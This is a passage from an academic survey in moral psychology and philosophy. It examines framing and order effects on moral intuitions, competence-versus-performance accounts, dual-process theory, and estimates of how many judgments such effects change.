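Andow grants, for the sake of argument, that framing rarely changes which verdict people give, but argues that its effects would still be a problem. Suppose people rate their agreement with a moral claim from 1 to 6, and the average is 1.2 under one wording and 2.5 under another. Both averages are below the midpoint of 3.5, so people tend to reject the claim either way, but less firmly under the second wording. Someone who counted only changed verdicts could miss this difference.

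The strength of an intuition matters because people weigh intuitions against each other. Andow imagines John, who feels strongly that it is wrong to claim benefits without a legal entitlement and only weakly that the state should support people with certain disabilities. Jane has the same two intuitions with the strengths reversed. They agree on both points but would probably design very different benefits systems. A brief effect could also have lasting consequences if it makes a student dismiss a position in class and never work on it.

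Andow suggests that philosophers could ignore the strength of their intuitions and use only the verdicts, but he worries that they weigh intuitions by strength too automatically to stop.

This problem also affects defenders of moral competence, even though the rules of Mikhail's moral grammar only classify acts as permissible or forbidden and do not specify how strongly anyone should feel about them. Rawls counts a judgment as considered only if the person makes it with confidence, so the wording of a case can determine whether a verdict counts as data about competence. If a woman gives the same answer under two wordings but is confident only under the first, only her first answer counts.

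### What the competence theorist can concede

Sinnott-Armstrong's argument is about the judgments people actually make, that is, their performance, so a defender of moral competence can accept all of it. Most readers are unreliable judges of the sentence about the nurse, the patient and the doctor, but they still know English.

The two sides also mean different things by "error". For Sinnott-Armstrong, an error is a false or incorrect moral judgment, but a performance error can result in a correct one. If someone's competence contains a bad principle, the framing of a case could cause a performance error that leads them to the right answer.

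This concession weakens the competence theorist's position. Suppose a woman suspects that her verdict was a performance error and wants to know what her competence implies. She has to reason from facts such as that she was tired, missed a word, and answered differently after a night's sleep. She is then relying on other beliefs to support her verdict, as Sinnott-Armstrong says she must. So the competence view does not rescue intuitionism, and at best offers a way of finding that support.

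The sceptic replies that it cannot offer even that, because theorists know the competence only through the same unreliable judgments. This is wrong as a general principle, since unreliable answers can support a reliable conclusion if their errors are independent. If 21 people each have an independent 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. But framing effects are a bias, and averaging does not reduce bias. Pooling answers to both wordings cancels the bias only if the wordings shift judgments equally in opposite directions, and we cannot tell from the answers alone whether they do.

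The sceptic's reply therefore fails for bad smells, because everyone can agree that the judgment made in clean air is the undisturbed one. It succeeds for the disease problem, at least until someone finds a reason, other than the verdicts themselves, to think that one of the wordings distorts judgment.

Thomas argues, in a thesis on Sinnott-Armstrong's argument, that many biases in moral intuitions come from biased non-moral judgments, so correcting those judgments would remove the unreliability. This would help readers who make the arithmetic mistake of not noticing that saving 200 of 600 people means letting 400 die, but it would not help people who see that the two programs are the same and still feel differently about them.

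Reflection may not be enough to find the distortion either. Rini, in *Psychology and the Aims of Normative Ethics*, observes that philosophers already discard intuitions they formed while drunk or tired, and that this always requires a normative premise about which conditions discredit a judgment. In an earlier article, quoted in the lecture notes *Framing Effects*, she argued that people cannot isolate the irrelevant influences by introspection and may wrongly believe they have. Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, is less troubled, because in reflective equilibrium only intuitions that stably survive critical scrutiny carry much weight. That policy is sensible, and it grants Sinnott-Armstrong most of what he asked for, since an intuition that has to survive scrutiny is no longer justified on its own.

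Kahneman has suggested that in some framing cases there is no underlying preference for the frame to distort, and that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". This would be worse for the competence view, because there would be no verdict behind the inconsistent answers for a theorist to recover. The lecture notes conclude that the evidence does not settle the matter, and Sinnott-Armstrong's argument does not depend on it.

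### Trained judgment

Some philosophers reply that experimenters have tested the wrong people. Moral philosophers practise keeping track of the details of a case and filling in what a brief description leaves out, so their intuitions might be reliable even if the intuitions of students and passers-by are not.

This defence works only if training both improves moral judgment and protects it against framing effects. The first does not imply the second, since training can make someone better at chess without protecting them from optical illusions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found no such protection against framing in the types of case they tested.

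Sinnott-Armstrong's wine example leaves room for experts, since he says that a drinker's impression that a wine is Californian should affect their estimate only if they are an experienced taster. But tasters can look at the label afterwards to find out whether they were right, and moral philosophers have nothing comparable to check. Their colleagues can usefully correct them when they misread a case or reason badly, but agreement among people with the same training may only reflect that training. And philosophers who trust an intuition because of their expertise are inferring from a belief about themselves that it is probably right, so they have accepted Sinnott-Armstrong's demand for support.

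Competence theorists have a separate reason to be wary of the defence. Rawls's early criteria exclude verdicts that people reach by consciously applying principles, and a philosopher who has spent years defending the principle of double effect may no longer be able to judge Ned and Oscar without it.

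## Inconsistency as the output of several systems

Competence theorists and Sinnott-Armstrong agree that when someone gives two conflicting verdicts on the same act, at least one verdict is mistaken. Some psychologists think this misdescribes what happened in the person's mind. If people have more than one system for judging acts, each verdict may be the normal output of a different system, and the wording of the case may only have affected which system prevailed. The two verdicts still cannot both be true, but on this view neither is a performance error, because there is no single body of moral knowledge for it to depart from.

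### Greene's dual-process account

The psychologist Joshua Greene developed the best-known theory of this kind to explain why most people approve of throwing the switch but not of pushing the man off the footbridge. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, describe how it works:

1. The thought of harming someone in a "personal" way, such as pushing him to his death, sets off a quick negative emotion. They compare it to an alarm bell, because it demands one response and is very hard to ignore.
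2. A slower process, which takes attention and effort, compares the outcomes and favours losing one life over losing five.
3. Throwing a switch does not set off the alarm, so the comparison of outcomes settles the matter and most people approve.
4. Pushing the man does set it off, and in most people the alarm overrides the comparison. Anyone who approves of the push has to overcome their emotional response first.

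In remarks published by Edge, Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are efficient and usually work well. The manual mode is slow and easy to get wrong, but a photographer can use it for new kinds of tasks. On this analogy, if the two modes lead to different moral judgments about the same case, the mind need not be malfunctioning.

Greene and colleagues tested the theory on harder cases. In one, villagers are hiding in a cellar from soldiers who will kill anyone they find, and a baby starts to cry. Its parent can save the group only by smothering it. People take a long time to judge this case and split fairly evenly. A brain region that responds when someone is drawn to two incompatible answers at once was more active during difficult dilemmas like this than during easy ones, such as whether to kill an unpopular boss. A region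 that supports deliberate control was also more active when people approved of the sacrifice than when they rejected it.

Brain activity that accompanies a judgment may not cause it, so experiments that change people's emotions are better evidence. Valdesolo and DeSteno showed some people a comedy sketch and others a neutral clip, and those who saw the comedy were more likely to approve of pushing the man. Koenigs, Young and colleagues studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which blunts emotion but leaves general intelligence largely intact. These patients judged cases like the switch as other people did, but they were more likely to approve of smothering the baby.

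It is less clear that the two processes compete. People given a distracting task took longer to approve of sacrifice but did so no less often, which Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* treats as evidence against the theory.

### Dilemmas that do not go away

In *How moral dilemmas illuminate cognitive structure*, Cushman and Greene argue that a question becomes a dilemma when two separable processes answer it differently, so that part of a person remains dissatisfied whichever answer they choose. They use this to explain why philosophers go on arguing about the same questions. Cushman and Young (2009), in *The psychology of dilemmas and the philosophy of morality*, add that key claims of rival moral theories come from these conflicting mechanisms.

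Cushman and Greene (2011), in *The Philosopher in the Theater*, apply this to a US Supreme Court case. In 1997 the court upheld New York's ban on physician-assisted suicide because it saw a moral difference between killing a patient and letting one die. Many people feel this difference but also find it odd, since in both cases the patient wants to die and dies because of the doctor's decision. Cushman and Greene trace the feeling to how people perceive causes. Someone who rolls a ball at bowling pins seems more responsible for their fall than someone who lets a rolling ball hit them, though nothing moral is at stake. Quick judgments of blame reflect this difference, and people have to think harder to condemn a harmful omission. In a brain-imaging study, the participants who condemned omissions most strongly showed the most activity in a region associated with the deliberate use of rules.

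Feeling torn does not show that two systems are at work. A judge at a piano competition can be torn between two equally good finalists while applying a single set of standards. The theory needs evidence that something can change one kind of answer without changing the other. The six patients provide some, since they differed from other people about the crying baby but not about the switch. The damage had not made them indifferent to killing, since they and everyone in the comparison group condemned a mother who threw her baby in a dumpster to avoid the cost of caring for it.

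### What sets off the alarm

Greene's early account did not specify what in the footbridge case triggers the emotional response. If it is the physical act of pushing, people should judge Ned and Oscar alike, because both men only throw a switch. But when Hauser and colleagues put these cases to about 5,000 people online, 55% said that Ned may throw it and 72% said that Oscar may. The main difference between the two stories is that Ned would be using a man's body to slow the trolley. Cushman and colleagues accept that harming someone as a means is probably part of what provokes the emotion. If so, the fast system follows something close to the principle of double effect, which Mikhail attributes to moral grammar. Kürthy (2019), in *"Ought Implies Can" as a Principle of the Moral Faculty*, goes further and argues that the dual-process approach lacks the concepts needed to study moral judgment,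 and that the comparison with language supplies them.

The psychologist Emmanuel Dupoux and the philosopher Pierre Jacob questioned the comparison between moral competence and grammar in *Universal Moral Grammar: A Critical Appraisal* (2007). They asked whether moral competence is modular, that is, a self-contained system, and whether it has the layered structure of a grammar. They concluded that grammatical concepts are of limited value for studying moral judgment.

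Whether an influence on moral judgment counts as a performance error depends partly on whether moral competence is modular, meaning separate from other mental systems. A speaker's mood does not change which sentences are grammatical in their language, so a linguist can safely treat mood as outside interference. But if emotions and everyday beliefs normally help to produce moral verdicts, a theorist who treats them as interference is assuming a boundary between moral competence and other systems that nobody has found.

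Cushman and colleagues summarise how Mikhail and other defenders of moral grammar reply to critics who give emotion a larger role. The defenders argue that people must work out who is doing what to whom, and why, before they can feel that pushing the man is wrong. They conclude that emotion comes after the moral judgment as well as after this analysis. The analysis does have to come before the emotion, but it does not follow that the judgment does too. People have to recognise a spider before they can be afraid of it, but they need not first conclude that it is dangerous. Similarly, someone could understand that the bystander is using a man to stop a trolley, feel horror, and judge the act wrong because of the horror.

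### Verdicts assembled when the question is asked

On Greene's theory, each person still has two fairly stable ways of judging. The psychologist Paul Slovic's work on preferences suggests that a person's answers may depend on something less stable.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets were worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. People often chose the safer bet in a pair but asked more for the riskier one when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of 173 participants, 127 asked more for the riskier bet in every pair in which they had chosen the safer one.

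A question about price probably draws attention to the amounts of money, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people often construct a preference while answering rather than recall one they already had. If moral verdicts are like this, it makes little sense to ask which program someone really favours in the disease problem, just as it makes little sense to ask which of the two bets the participants really preferred. Kahneman made the same point when he suggested that people have no underlying preference in some framing cases.

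People sometimes construct reasons for choices they have already made. In *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, Greene describes an experiment in which people chose among items that were in fact identical. They tended to pick those on the right, then justified their choice by citing features that all the items shared.

Verdicts can be much firmer than the reasons people give for them. In experiments by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, people who condemned sex between adult siblings first mentioned the risk of genetic defects in children. When they learned that the sister was infertile, they appealed to the family's embarrassment, and then to the siblings' own regret. Haidt's story ruled these out too, and many people finally said they knew it was wrong but did not know why. They kept their verdict as their reasons failed, so they were not making it up to suit the question.

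Slovic's view is more plausible for unfamiliar or finely balanced cases, and competence theorists can accept it there. Hauser and colleagues think that most people have no ready intuitions about stem cell research and need to hear the details and reason their way to an opinion. For such questions there may be no underlying verdict to recover, even if people have plenty of moral knowledge about other things.

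### The footbridge case in two wordings

Suppose a researcher asks a man whether a bystander may save five people by pushing a stranger off a footbridge, and he says yes. A month later she asks him whether the bystander may kill the stranger by pushing him off the footbridge, so that five people survive, and he says no.

For Mikhail, the first answer is the mistake. The rules of moral grammar forbid using the stranger as a means, however the question is worded, so the man must have overlooked something when he said yes. Perhaps the word "save" distracted him from what the bystander would do to the stranger. When he sees both questions together, he should withdraw his approval.

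A follower of Greene would expect the word "kill" to strengthen the alarm and the word "save" to direct attention to the five. On this view, each answer reflects a lasting feature of the man's psychology. He may settle on one answer when he sees the questions together, but he should still feel drawn to the other.

On the constructed view, he had no opinion about the push before the first question, and he formed a separate one in answer to each question. Showing him both wordings would not reveal which opinion was really his, because that would be a third question, and his answer might depend on its wording too.

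Some people reject their own moral judgment when they see what produced it. Cushman and Greene report that many people who noticed the role of physical force in their judgments rejected it as morally irrelevant. One participant wrote of having been "fooled by the line-pulling", which had seemed more passive than pushing. Defenders of a single competence predicted this, since people who make a slip should be able to recognise it. But the same thing would happen if the slower of Greene's two processes overrode the faster one. The participant's regret does not show that the first judgment was a slip, because a person whose emotion prevailed on reflection might equally regret having relied on arithmetic.

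### One faculty with several parts

The competence theorist's best reply is to accept that there are several systems and argue that they belong to one competence. Hauser, Young and Cushman (2008) argue this in *On Misreading the Linguistic Analogy*, replying to two critics, the philosophers Jesse Prinz and Ron Mallon. The language faculty has subsystems for sounds, word structure, meaning and syntax. Brain damage can even impair how people represent vowels in writing but not consonants, or the reverse, and nobody infers that linguistic competence doesn't exist. The moral faculty might have parts too. When Hauser and colleagues asked people to justify their verdicts, 80% could state the distinction between harmful actions and omissions that their judgments followed, but only 30% could state the one between intended and merely foreseen harm. Principles that differ so much in how easily people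 can state them may well belong to different subsystems.

The analogy with language is limited, however, because the subsystems for sounds and for syntax do different jobs, whereas Greene's two processes produce conflicting judgments about whether the bystander may push the man. A moral faculty that contains both processes must have some way of resolving the conflict, and a theorist has to specify that method before anyone can tell when it has gone wrong.

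The other option is to treat one of the processes as interference from outside the faculty. The strong version of the theory that Hauser and colleagues first proposed treats emotion this way. On this view, an unconscious appraisal of causes and consequences constitutes moral competence, and emotion is part of performance. They therefore predicted that if someone could switch off the brain's emotional circuits, moral behaviour would suffer but moral judgments would stay normal.

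The six patients' abnormal judgments of the most difficult cases are evidence against this prediction. In the reply to Prinz and Mallon, Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that emotion may be important in shaping the information that reaches the moral faculty. They also describe a model in which the feeling is part of that information, which would require a moral principle such as "if it produces negative affect, it is morally wrong". The alarm would then be part of the competence after all, as an input to one of its rules.

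Three accounts of emotion's role fit the same verdicts but disagree about who has made an error. If emotional alarm is part of moral competence, the people who approved of the push because they had just watched a comedy sketch made a performance error, since amusement weakened a response that should have counted. If the alarm is interference, the people who reject the push because of it make the error, and patients with brain damage show their moral competence more clearly than healthy people do. If both processes belong to the competence and nothing ranks them, neither answer is an error.

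Reflection is not an independent way to rank the two processes. Cushman and Greene describe a study of about 280 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, who judged cases like the switch and cases like the footbridge in one order or the other, then said whether they endorsed the principle of double effect. Those who saw the switch-type case first were about 30% more likely to endorse it, and the effect was just as strong among ethicists with doctorates. Philosophers' endorsement of a principle they might use to decide between their conflicting reactions therefore depended partly on which reaction they had first.

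Greene and Young (2020) doubt that morality has more than a few neural mechanisms of its own, if any. They compare morality to the category of vehicles, which may have pedals, sails or nuclear reactors and are grouped together only by their function. In their view, the psychological mechanisms that make up morality allow otherwise selfish individuals to benefit from cooperation. An error could then be a failure of one of these mechanisms to perform its function. But in the man who gave two answers about the footbridge, the alarm and the comparison of outcomes may both have been working properly.

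Defenders of a single competence have not settled its boundary either. Hauser and colleagues think evolution has given people strong biases, including one against sex with close relatives, but they are agnostic about whether such biases belong to moral competence or to performance. They therefore cannot say whether the people who kept condemning the siblings in Haidt's story were using their moral knowledge or departing from it.

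## Variation as a reasonable response

The accounts so far assume that the man who answered the footbridge question twice was judging the same case both times. Some psychologists and philosophers doubt that participants in many experiments on inconsistency are doing this. They argue that experimenters often overlook a real difference between the two questions, and that people who answer differently are responding sensibly to that difference. If so, neither answer has to be a performance error, even if each person has a single, stable moral competence.

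### What a choice of words gives away

A doctor can describe the same treatment by saying that 80% of patients survive for five years or that 20% die within five years. People are more willing to accept it when they hear about survival. Researchers have usually concluded that this difference is irrational, because the two descriptions are logically equivalent. Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing effects and rationality* that a rational patient could respond differently to them, because the patient learns both the survival rate and that the doctor chose to mention survival. Doctors do not pick their words at random, so the choice can be evidence of what they think of the treatment.

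Suppose doctors mention survival 70% of the time when a treatment is better than the usual one and 40% of the time when it is worse, and otherwise mention deaths. A patient who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should put the chance that the treatment is better at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4), or about 64%, after hearing about survival, and at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6), or about 33%, after hearing about deaths. The two wordings should affect the patient differently whenever doctors are more likely to mention survival for a better treatment. Sher and McKenzie conclude that a change of wording should make no difference only if the wordings are *information equivalent*, meaning that a listener can draw no relevant conclusion from the speaker's choice between them.

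McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, compare laboratory findings of this kind with an optical illusion, a drawing of two tables whose tops have the same dimensions on the page although one looks longer and narrower. The visual system treats the drawing as a scene with depth, which would usually be right in a real room. A patient who lost his sight at three and regained it 40 years later does not see the illusion, because he has trouble seeing depth. Similarly, a person might be immune to framing because they fail to notice a doctor's choice of words.

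Levy (2022) describes framing as implicit testimony in *Framing provides reasons*. If a colleague says that a plan will eliminate 40 of the company's 100 jobs, rather than that it will keep 60, she probably thinks it is a bad plan. If she knows the company well, her opinion is a reason to think so too.

This works less well for trolley cases. The story already supplies the relevant facts, and its anonymous author has no special knowledge of right and wrong, so even if the word "kill" reveals that the author disapproves of turning the trolley, respondents have little reason to defer. Sher and McKenzie themselves think the evidence is strong for descriptions of a single proportion, like the survival rate, but less clear for choices between a certain outcome and a gamble, like the disease problem.

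### "At least 200"

Readers may not interpret the two wordings of the disease problem as logically equivalent. Someone who says yes when asked whether they have ten pounds is not denying that they have twelve. Similarly, a reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" to mean that at least 400 will.

On this reading, the popular answers make sense. Suppose a reader thinks program A is equally likely to save 200 people or 300. Then A saves 250 on average, 50 more than the gamble. If the same reader thinks 400 or 500 deaths are equally likely under program C, then C saves 150 on average, 50 fewer than the gamble. The gamble saves 200 on average under both wordings, because it saves either everybody or nobody and so "at least" doesn't apply to it. A reader who wants to save as many lives as possible should therefore choose the certain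 option under the first wording and the gamble under the second.

The psychologist David Mandel tested this with a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region. Of 147 participants, 64% said they had taken the number in the certain option to mean "at least", and 30% "exactly". The framing effect appeared in the first group but not the second. However, the second group had only about 44 people, divided between two wordings, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect among them.

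Mandel also predicted that the effect would disappear if the wording were "exactly 200 people". In a test reported on Data Colada, a blog about methods in behavioural science, people's choices still depended on the frame. Reading the numbers as minimums therefore probably explains only part of the effect. Even so, *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference* (Mandel, 2022) is right that if two descriptions are not equivalent, different responses to them are no evidence of whether people are rational.

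### Dabbagh's clearer questions

Misreadings also affect experiments on moral judgment. Andow asked people whether certain facts count for or against an act, for example whether the death of the man on the footbridge counts against pushing him. Framing mostly did not affect their answers, but in one experiment only 72% agreed with such statements, which is surprisingly few for claims so obvious.

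In *Intuitions about moral relevance*, Dabbagh (2021) suspected that some participants had taken "counts against" to mean "is a decisive reason not to do it". Someone who read it that way and thought the push was right overall would have disagreed with the statement. Dabbagh reran two of the experiments, with 427 and 399 people, and gave about half of them Andow's wording. The rest first said whether the agent should act, and then read that the next questions were about single aspects of the act, each considered on its own. They answered these by choosing "agree" or "disagree" instead of a point on a six-point scale.

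| | Original wording | Clarified wording |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the statements, first experiment | 70% | 90% |
| Agreed with the statements, second experiment | 66% | 87% |
| Answered inconsistently across the two cases, first experiment | 23% | 10% |
| Answered inconsistently across the two cases, second experiment | 26% | 12% |

An order effect also disappeared. With the original wording, 91% of participants who read the trolley case first agreed that saving five people counts in favour of diverting the trolley, but only 62% of those who had just read about the footbridge agreed. With the clarified wording, the figures were 95% and 93%.

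Dabbagh also asked participants who is the smallest if Peter is taller than Alex and Alex is taller than Max. About one in ten got this wrong, close to the proportion who still answered the clarified moral questions inconsistently. Carelessness could account for most of the remaining inconsistency.

Because Dabbagh changed several things at once, we can't tell which of them helped. The new statements claimed both that something is a negative aspect of the act and that it counts against doing it, and people may have been agreeing mainly with the first claim. Participants had only two possible answers, so they could not show the kind of framing effect Andow worries about, in which people agree less strongly in one condition than in another. The statements also concern reasons rather than verdicts, so a person could agree every time that one death counts against diverting the trolley and saving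 five counts in favour, and still change their mind about whether to divert it.

### Learning from an earlier case

Order effects may be reasonable when people judge each case as they come to it. Someone who reads the footbridge case first judges the switch case with information that someone who starts with the switch case lacks. Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, call such a difference an *updating effect*. They reserve the term *genuine ordering effect* for differences that remain when everyone has seen all the cases before judging. They argue that an updating effect is not by itself a reason to think a judgment unreliable. They add that perception, memory and testimony are also sensitive to order, so treating every judgment with an order effect as unreliable would discredit nearly everything we believe.

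In one experiment, people rated how far they agreed with controversial beliefs, judged a series of moral dilemmas, and then rated the beliefs again. One dilemma was about killing a healthy person to give their organs to five patients. Most people reject this, and after considering it, participants agreed less with a utilitarian principle they had strongly endorsed. Philosophers do the same when they give up a principle because of a counterexample, and nobody calls that a performance error.

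An earlier question can also settle what a vague later one means. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, found that people's views on how much punishment someone deserved depended on whether they had first judged how wrong the behaviour was. In one of their stories, Steve puts a box on a shelf that he believes will hold it, but the shelf breaks and hurts Nathan. Someone deciding on a punishment could focus on Steve's innocent belief or on Nathan's injury, but will probably have the belief in mind if they have just considered whether Steve did wrong.

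The philosophers Kumar and Campbell have a more specific theory of what people learn, which they call consistency reasoning. As Rehren and Blunden (2024) explain it in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, a person notices that they have given different verdicts on two cases that seem to them alike in every morally relevant respect, and then revises the verdict that is harder to defend. Kumar and Campbell use this to explain why people are more likely to rate the push and the switch as equally good or bad if they judge the push first. On their account, these people see no morally relevant difference between the cases and conclude that both must have the same answer.

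Rehren and Blunden are unconvinced, and with good reason. The three papers that Kumar and Campbell cite measured order effects and did not mention consistency reasoning. There is also evidence for other explanations of the same results, for example that the first dilemma makes a causal structure salient and people carry it over to the second. Rehren and Blunden add that in one of the papers the order of the cases changed ratings of the switch by only half a point on a seven-point scale. Since a small change of mind can still be reasonable, the size of the effect matters mainly to Kumar and Campbell's larger claim that consistency reasoning drives moral progress, such as the rejection of slavery.

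*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) reports a more direct test of whether people learn something from earlier cases. In one experiment, participants acted as jurors in the trial of sailors who had killed an apprentice so that the others could live. Of the 102 people who saw only this case, 72 voted to convict. Another 98 first judged a similar case that raised the possibility of choosing the victim by lottery, and they were fairly lenient about it. But 90 of them then convicted the sailors who had killed the apprentice. Consistency reasoning predicts the opposite, since leniency in the first case should carry over to the second.

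The natural explanation is that the first case showed these jurors a fairer way to choose. To test this, the researchers had a prosecutor tell a third group that a lottery would have been fairer. Of those 100 people, 75 convicted, hardly more than without the remark. People may learn less from a prosecutor's neutral remark than from deciding a gruesome case. Or the jurors may have learned nothing about lotteries, and the second case may have looked worse by contrast with the first.

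Learning also cannot explain every order effect among experts. Philosophers were more likely to endorse the principle of double effect if they had started with a switch-type case, even though all of them had judged both types of case before being asked about the principle. Order can carry information, as when a parent's laugh turns into a scowl, but the order of cases in a questionnaire is not evidence for or against double effect.

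### Reasons that a description brings out

A person's values may also not determine which of two options is better. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the usual case against framing effects assumes that one option is always better by a person's own values, unless the two are exactly equal. They see no reason why rational people must have values that precise.

Suppose a woman thinks that a death she causes is between four and six times as bad as a death she fails to prevent, and has no more exact view. Her values forbid killing one person to save three and allow killing one to save ten, but they do not settle whether she may kill one to save five. If she says yes when the question mentions saving and no when it mentions killing, neither answer conflicts with her values. Researchers could distinguish her from someone who finds the two options exactly equal by adding a small benefit to one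 option, such as sparing a sixth person a broken leg. The benefit would decide the matter for that person but leave her undecided.

Values can also conflict. McKenzie and colleagues mention Sartre's student, who was torn between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that in such conflicts it can be rational to value one act differently under two descriptions, even while knowing that both fit it. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who can sail for Troy only if he sacrifices his daughter. Agamemnon would rather follow the goddess Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, and he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Each description brings out something that matters about the act, and someone who considered only one would miss a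 reason for or against it.

Bermúdez is right that people need more than one description to see all the reasons. But Agamemnon still has to decide, and describing the sacrifice in two ways cannot make it both permissible and impermissible. His divided feelings may be reasonable, but two opposite verdicts would be reasonable only if his values did not settle the matter. McKenzie and colleagues say that the theory of rational choice under unresolved conflict is far from settled, and that Bermúdez does not use his account to explain simple cases like the disease problem. Mandel finds the account unconvincing because it says so little about whether the descriptions in framing experiments are equivalent.

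Bermúdez thinks that participants in the standard experiments usually back down when someone points out that the options are the same. But McKenzie and colleagues cite recent findings that many participants did not think it unreasonable to respond differently to different frames, and that hearing arguments for and against this barely changed their views. If the same is true of moral verdicts, it counts against the performance-error view, which predicts that people will disown one of two conflicting answers when they see them together.

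### Inconsistencies that remain

When a person judges an identical question differently a week later, wording, learning and attention to different reasons do little to show that the change is reasonable. The question conveys the same information and draws attention to the same reasons both times. The person may have learned something in between, but then they should usually be able to say what it was. They could also say that their values leave the question open, which is believable if they found the case hard, but not if they were certain of each answer when they gave it.

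Someone who condemns an act more harshly because of a bad smell has learned nothing about the act. Likewise, the wording of Tversky and Kahneman's questions about money could not make a 25% chance of $240 better than a 25% chance of $250.

Anyone who calls a judgment an error first has to show that the two presentations were equivalent to the person judging them, not just to the experimenter. Researchers can ask participants what they took the numbers to mean, or state both how many people will live and how many will die. They can also explain that a coin toss decided which wording each person saw, and show everyone all the cases before asking for a verdict. If people's answers still depend on the presentation after these steps, it is much harder to say that they were judging different cases.

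Both Sinnott-Armstrong and the defenders of moral competence need to check that people understood the two versions of a case in the same way, because two judgments conflict only if they are about the same case. Defenders who skipped this check would also lose good data. In the Asian disease problem, for example, a reader who takes "200" to mean "at least 200" and chooses the certain program may be giving exactly the answer their competence implies for the program they had in mind.

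## The size, pattern and persistence of the inconsistencies

Most experiments on inconsistent moral judgments compare separate groups, so their results come as pairs of percentages. Philosophers have tried to use these to estimate how many people a change of wording or order would affect.

### What a difference between groups shows

In an experiment by Haidt and Baron (1996), Nick is selling a car from a defective model year and lies about it to the buyer, Kathy. Participants rated how immoral the lie was if Kathy was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. Of those who read the stranger version first, 88% thought it worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton infers a 22% chance that the order determined any given participant's judgment. Her estimate of one judgment in five is the average of such differences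 over the significant effects in her survey.

The data are also consistent with a higher figure. Anyone whose answer depends on the order disagrees under exactly one of the two orders. Out of 100 people, 12 would disagree after starting with the stranger and 34 after starting with the friend. If the 12 are all among the 34, only the other 22 change their answer. If none of the 12 are among the 34, all 46 change their answer. In general, if a fraction *p* agrees under one condition and a fraction *q* under the other, the fraction who would change is at least |*p* − *q*| and at most the smaller of *p* + *q* and 2 − *p* − *q*.

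| Judgment | What varied | Agreed in each group | Fewest who would change | Most who would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The certain program is better (disease problem) | Wording | 72% and 22% | 50% | 94% |
| Lying to a friend is worse than lying to a stranger | Order | 88% and 66% | 22% | 46% |
| Throwing the switch is acceptable | Order | 94% and 78% | 16% | 28% |
| Pushing the man is acceptable | Order | 46% and 48% | 2% | 94% |

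The two trolley results come from Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello (2008). Their footbridge percentages are consistent with order making no difference, but also with 94% of people changing their answer depending on the order, about half of them in each direction. Nobody thinks this happened, but an experiment with separate groups cannot rule it out.

McDonald and colleagues object that Demaree-Cotton's method measures a difference between groups, which is not the chance that the frame determined a randomly chosen person's judgment, and which hides differences between people and between types of judgment. Demaree-Cotton's figure is right only if nobody moves against the general trend. She assumes this, since she expects no change from people who gave the answer their frame discouraged. The assumption is less safe for order than for wording, because an earlier case can pull some people towards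 the same verdict and push others away from it by contrast. The objection is therefore correct, and it helps Sinnott-Armstrong, because dropping the assumption can only raise her figure. However, her average leaves out the comparisons with no significant effect, and including them would lower it.

Even on her assumption, 22% is an average across groups with very different rates. Of 100 people who start with the friend, 34 say that lying to a friend is no worse, and 22 of those 34, or 65%, would have said the opposite in the other order. Of 100 people who start with the stranger, 88 say that lying to a friend is worse, and 22 of those 88, or 25%, would have said the opposite in the other order. Demaree-Cotton uses the average because people outside a laboratory rarely know which frame they have met. But someone who does know, such as a philosopher rereading the paper in which they first met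 a case, should use the figure for the frame they met and the judgment they made.

A difference between groups shown different frames also measures only bias, because people who answer at random do so in both groups, which shrinks the difference. Testing the same people under both frames has the opposite drawback, since it counts every change of answer, whether or not the frame caused it. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested four types of framing effect in this way and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. To know how many of the changes in such a study are due to framing, a researcher also has to know how often people change their answer when the question stays the same.

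### Wording

McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants, that described the same cases positively ("lives saved") or negatively ("lives lost"). When separate groups saw each wording, the average effect was *d* = 0.50, where *d* is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual answers. If opinion on a question is evenly divided overall, an effect of this size means that roughly 60% favour an option under one wording and 40% under the other. Experiments that showed both wordings to the same people had an average of 0.67, but this does not mean the effect was larger, because their *d* is calculated using the standard deviation of the changes in people's answers.

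Journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, and there were clear signs of this bias. Small experiments tended to report larger effects than big ones, and a suspicious number of results lay at the threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues estimated that 93 weak results were missing and added estimates of them to the data. The average fell to 0.22, or about 54% against 46% in the example. This correction assumes that unpublished results explain why small experiments found larger effects. Small experiments may also have differed from big ones in design, so the true average could be above or below 0.22.

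The effects also varied far more than chance would produce. Before the correction, the estimated standard deviation of the true effects was about 0.32, so an effect slightly below 0 or slightly above 1 would not be surprising.

Most of the evidence comes from one story and its variants. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues classified by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem and 91 from variants with a different catastrophe or number of lives. Effects from the original problem averaged 0.55, and all the others averaged 0.46. Since the variants alone averaged 0.53, the remaining 36 effects must have averaged much less, perhaps about 0.3, before any correction for publication bias. Tversky and Kahneman's result works out at about 1.2, more than twice the average for their problem.

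Wording seems to matter less in trolley cases. *Reliability of Moral Decision Making* reports an experiment with 1,040 participants in which framing did not significantly affect choices in the trolley dilemma.
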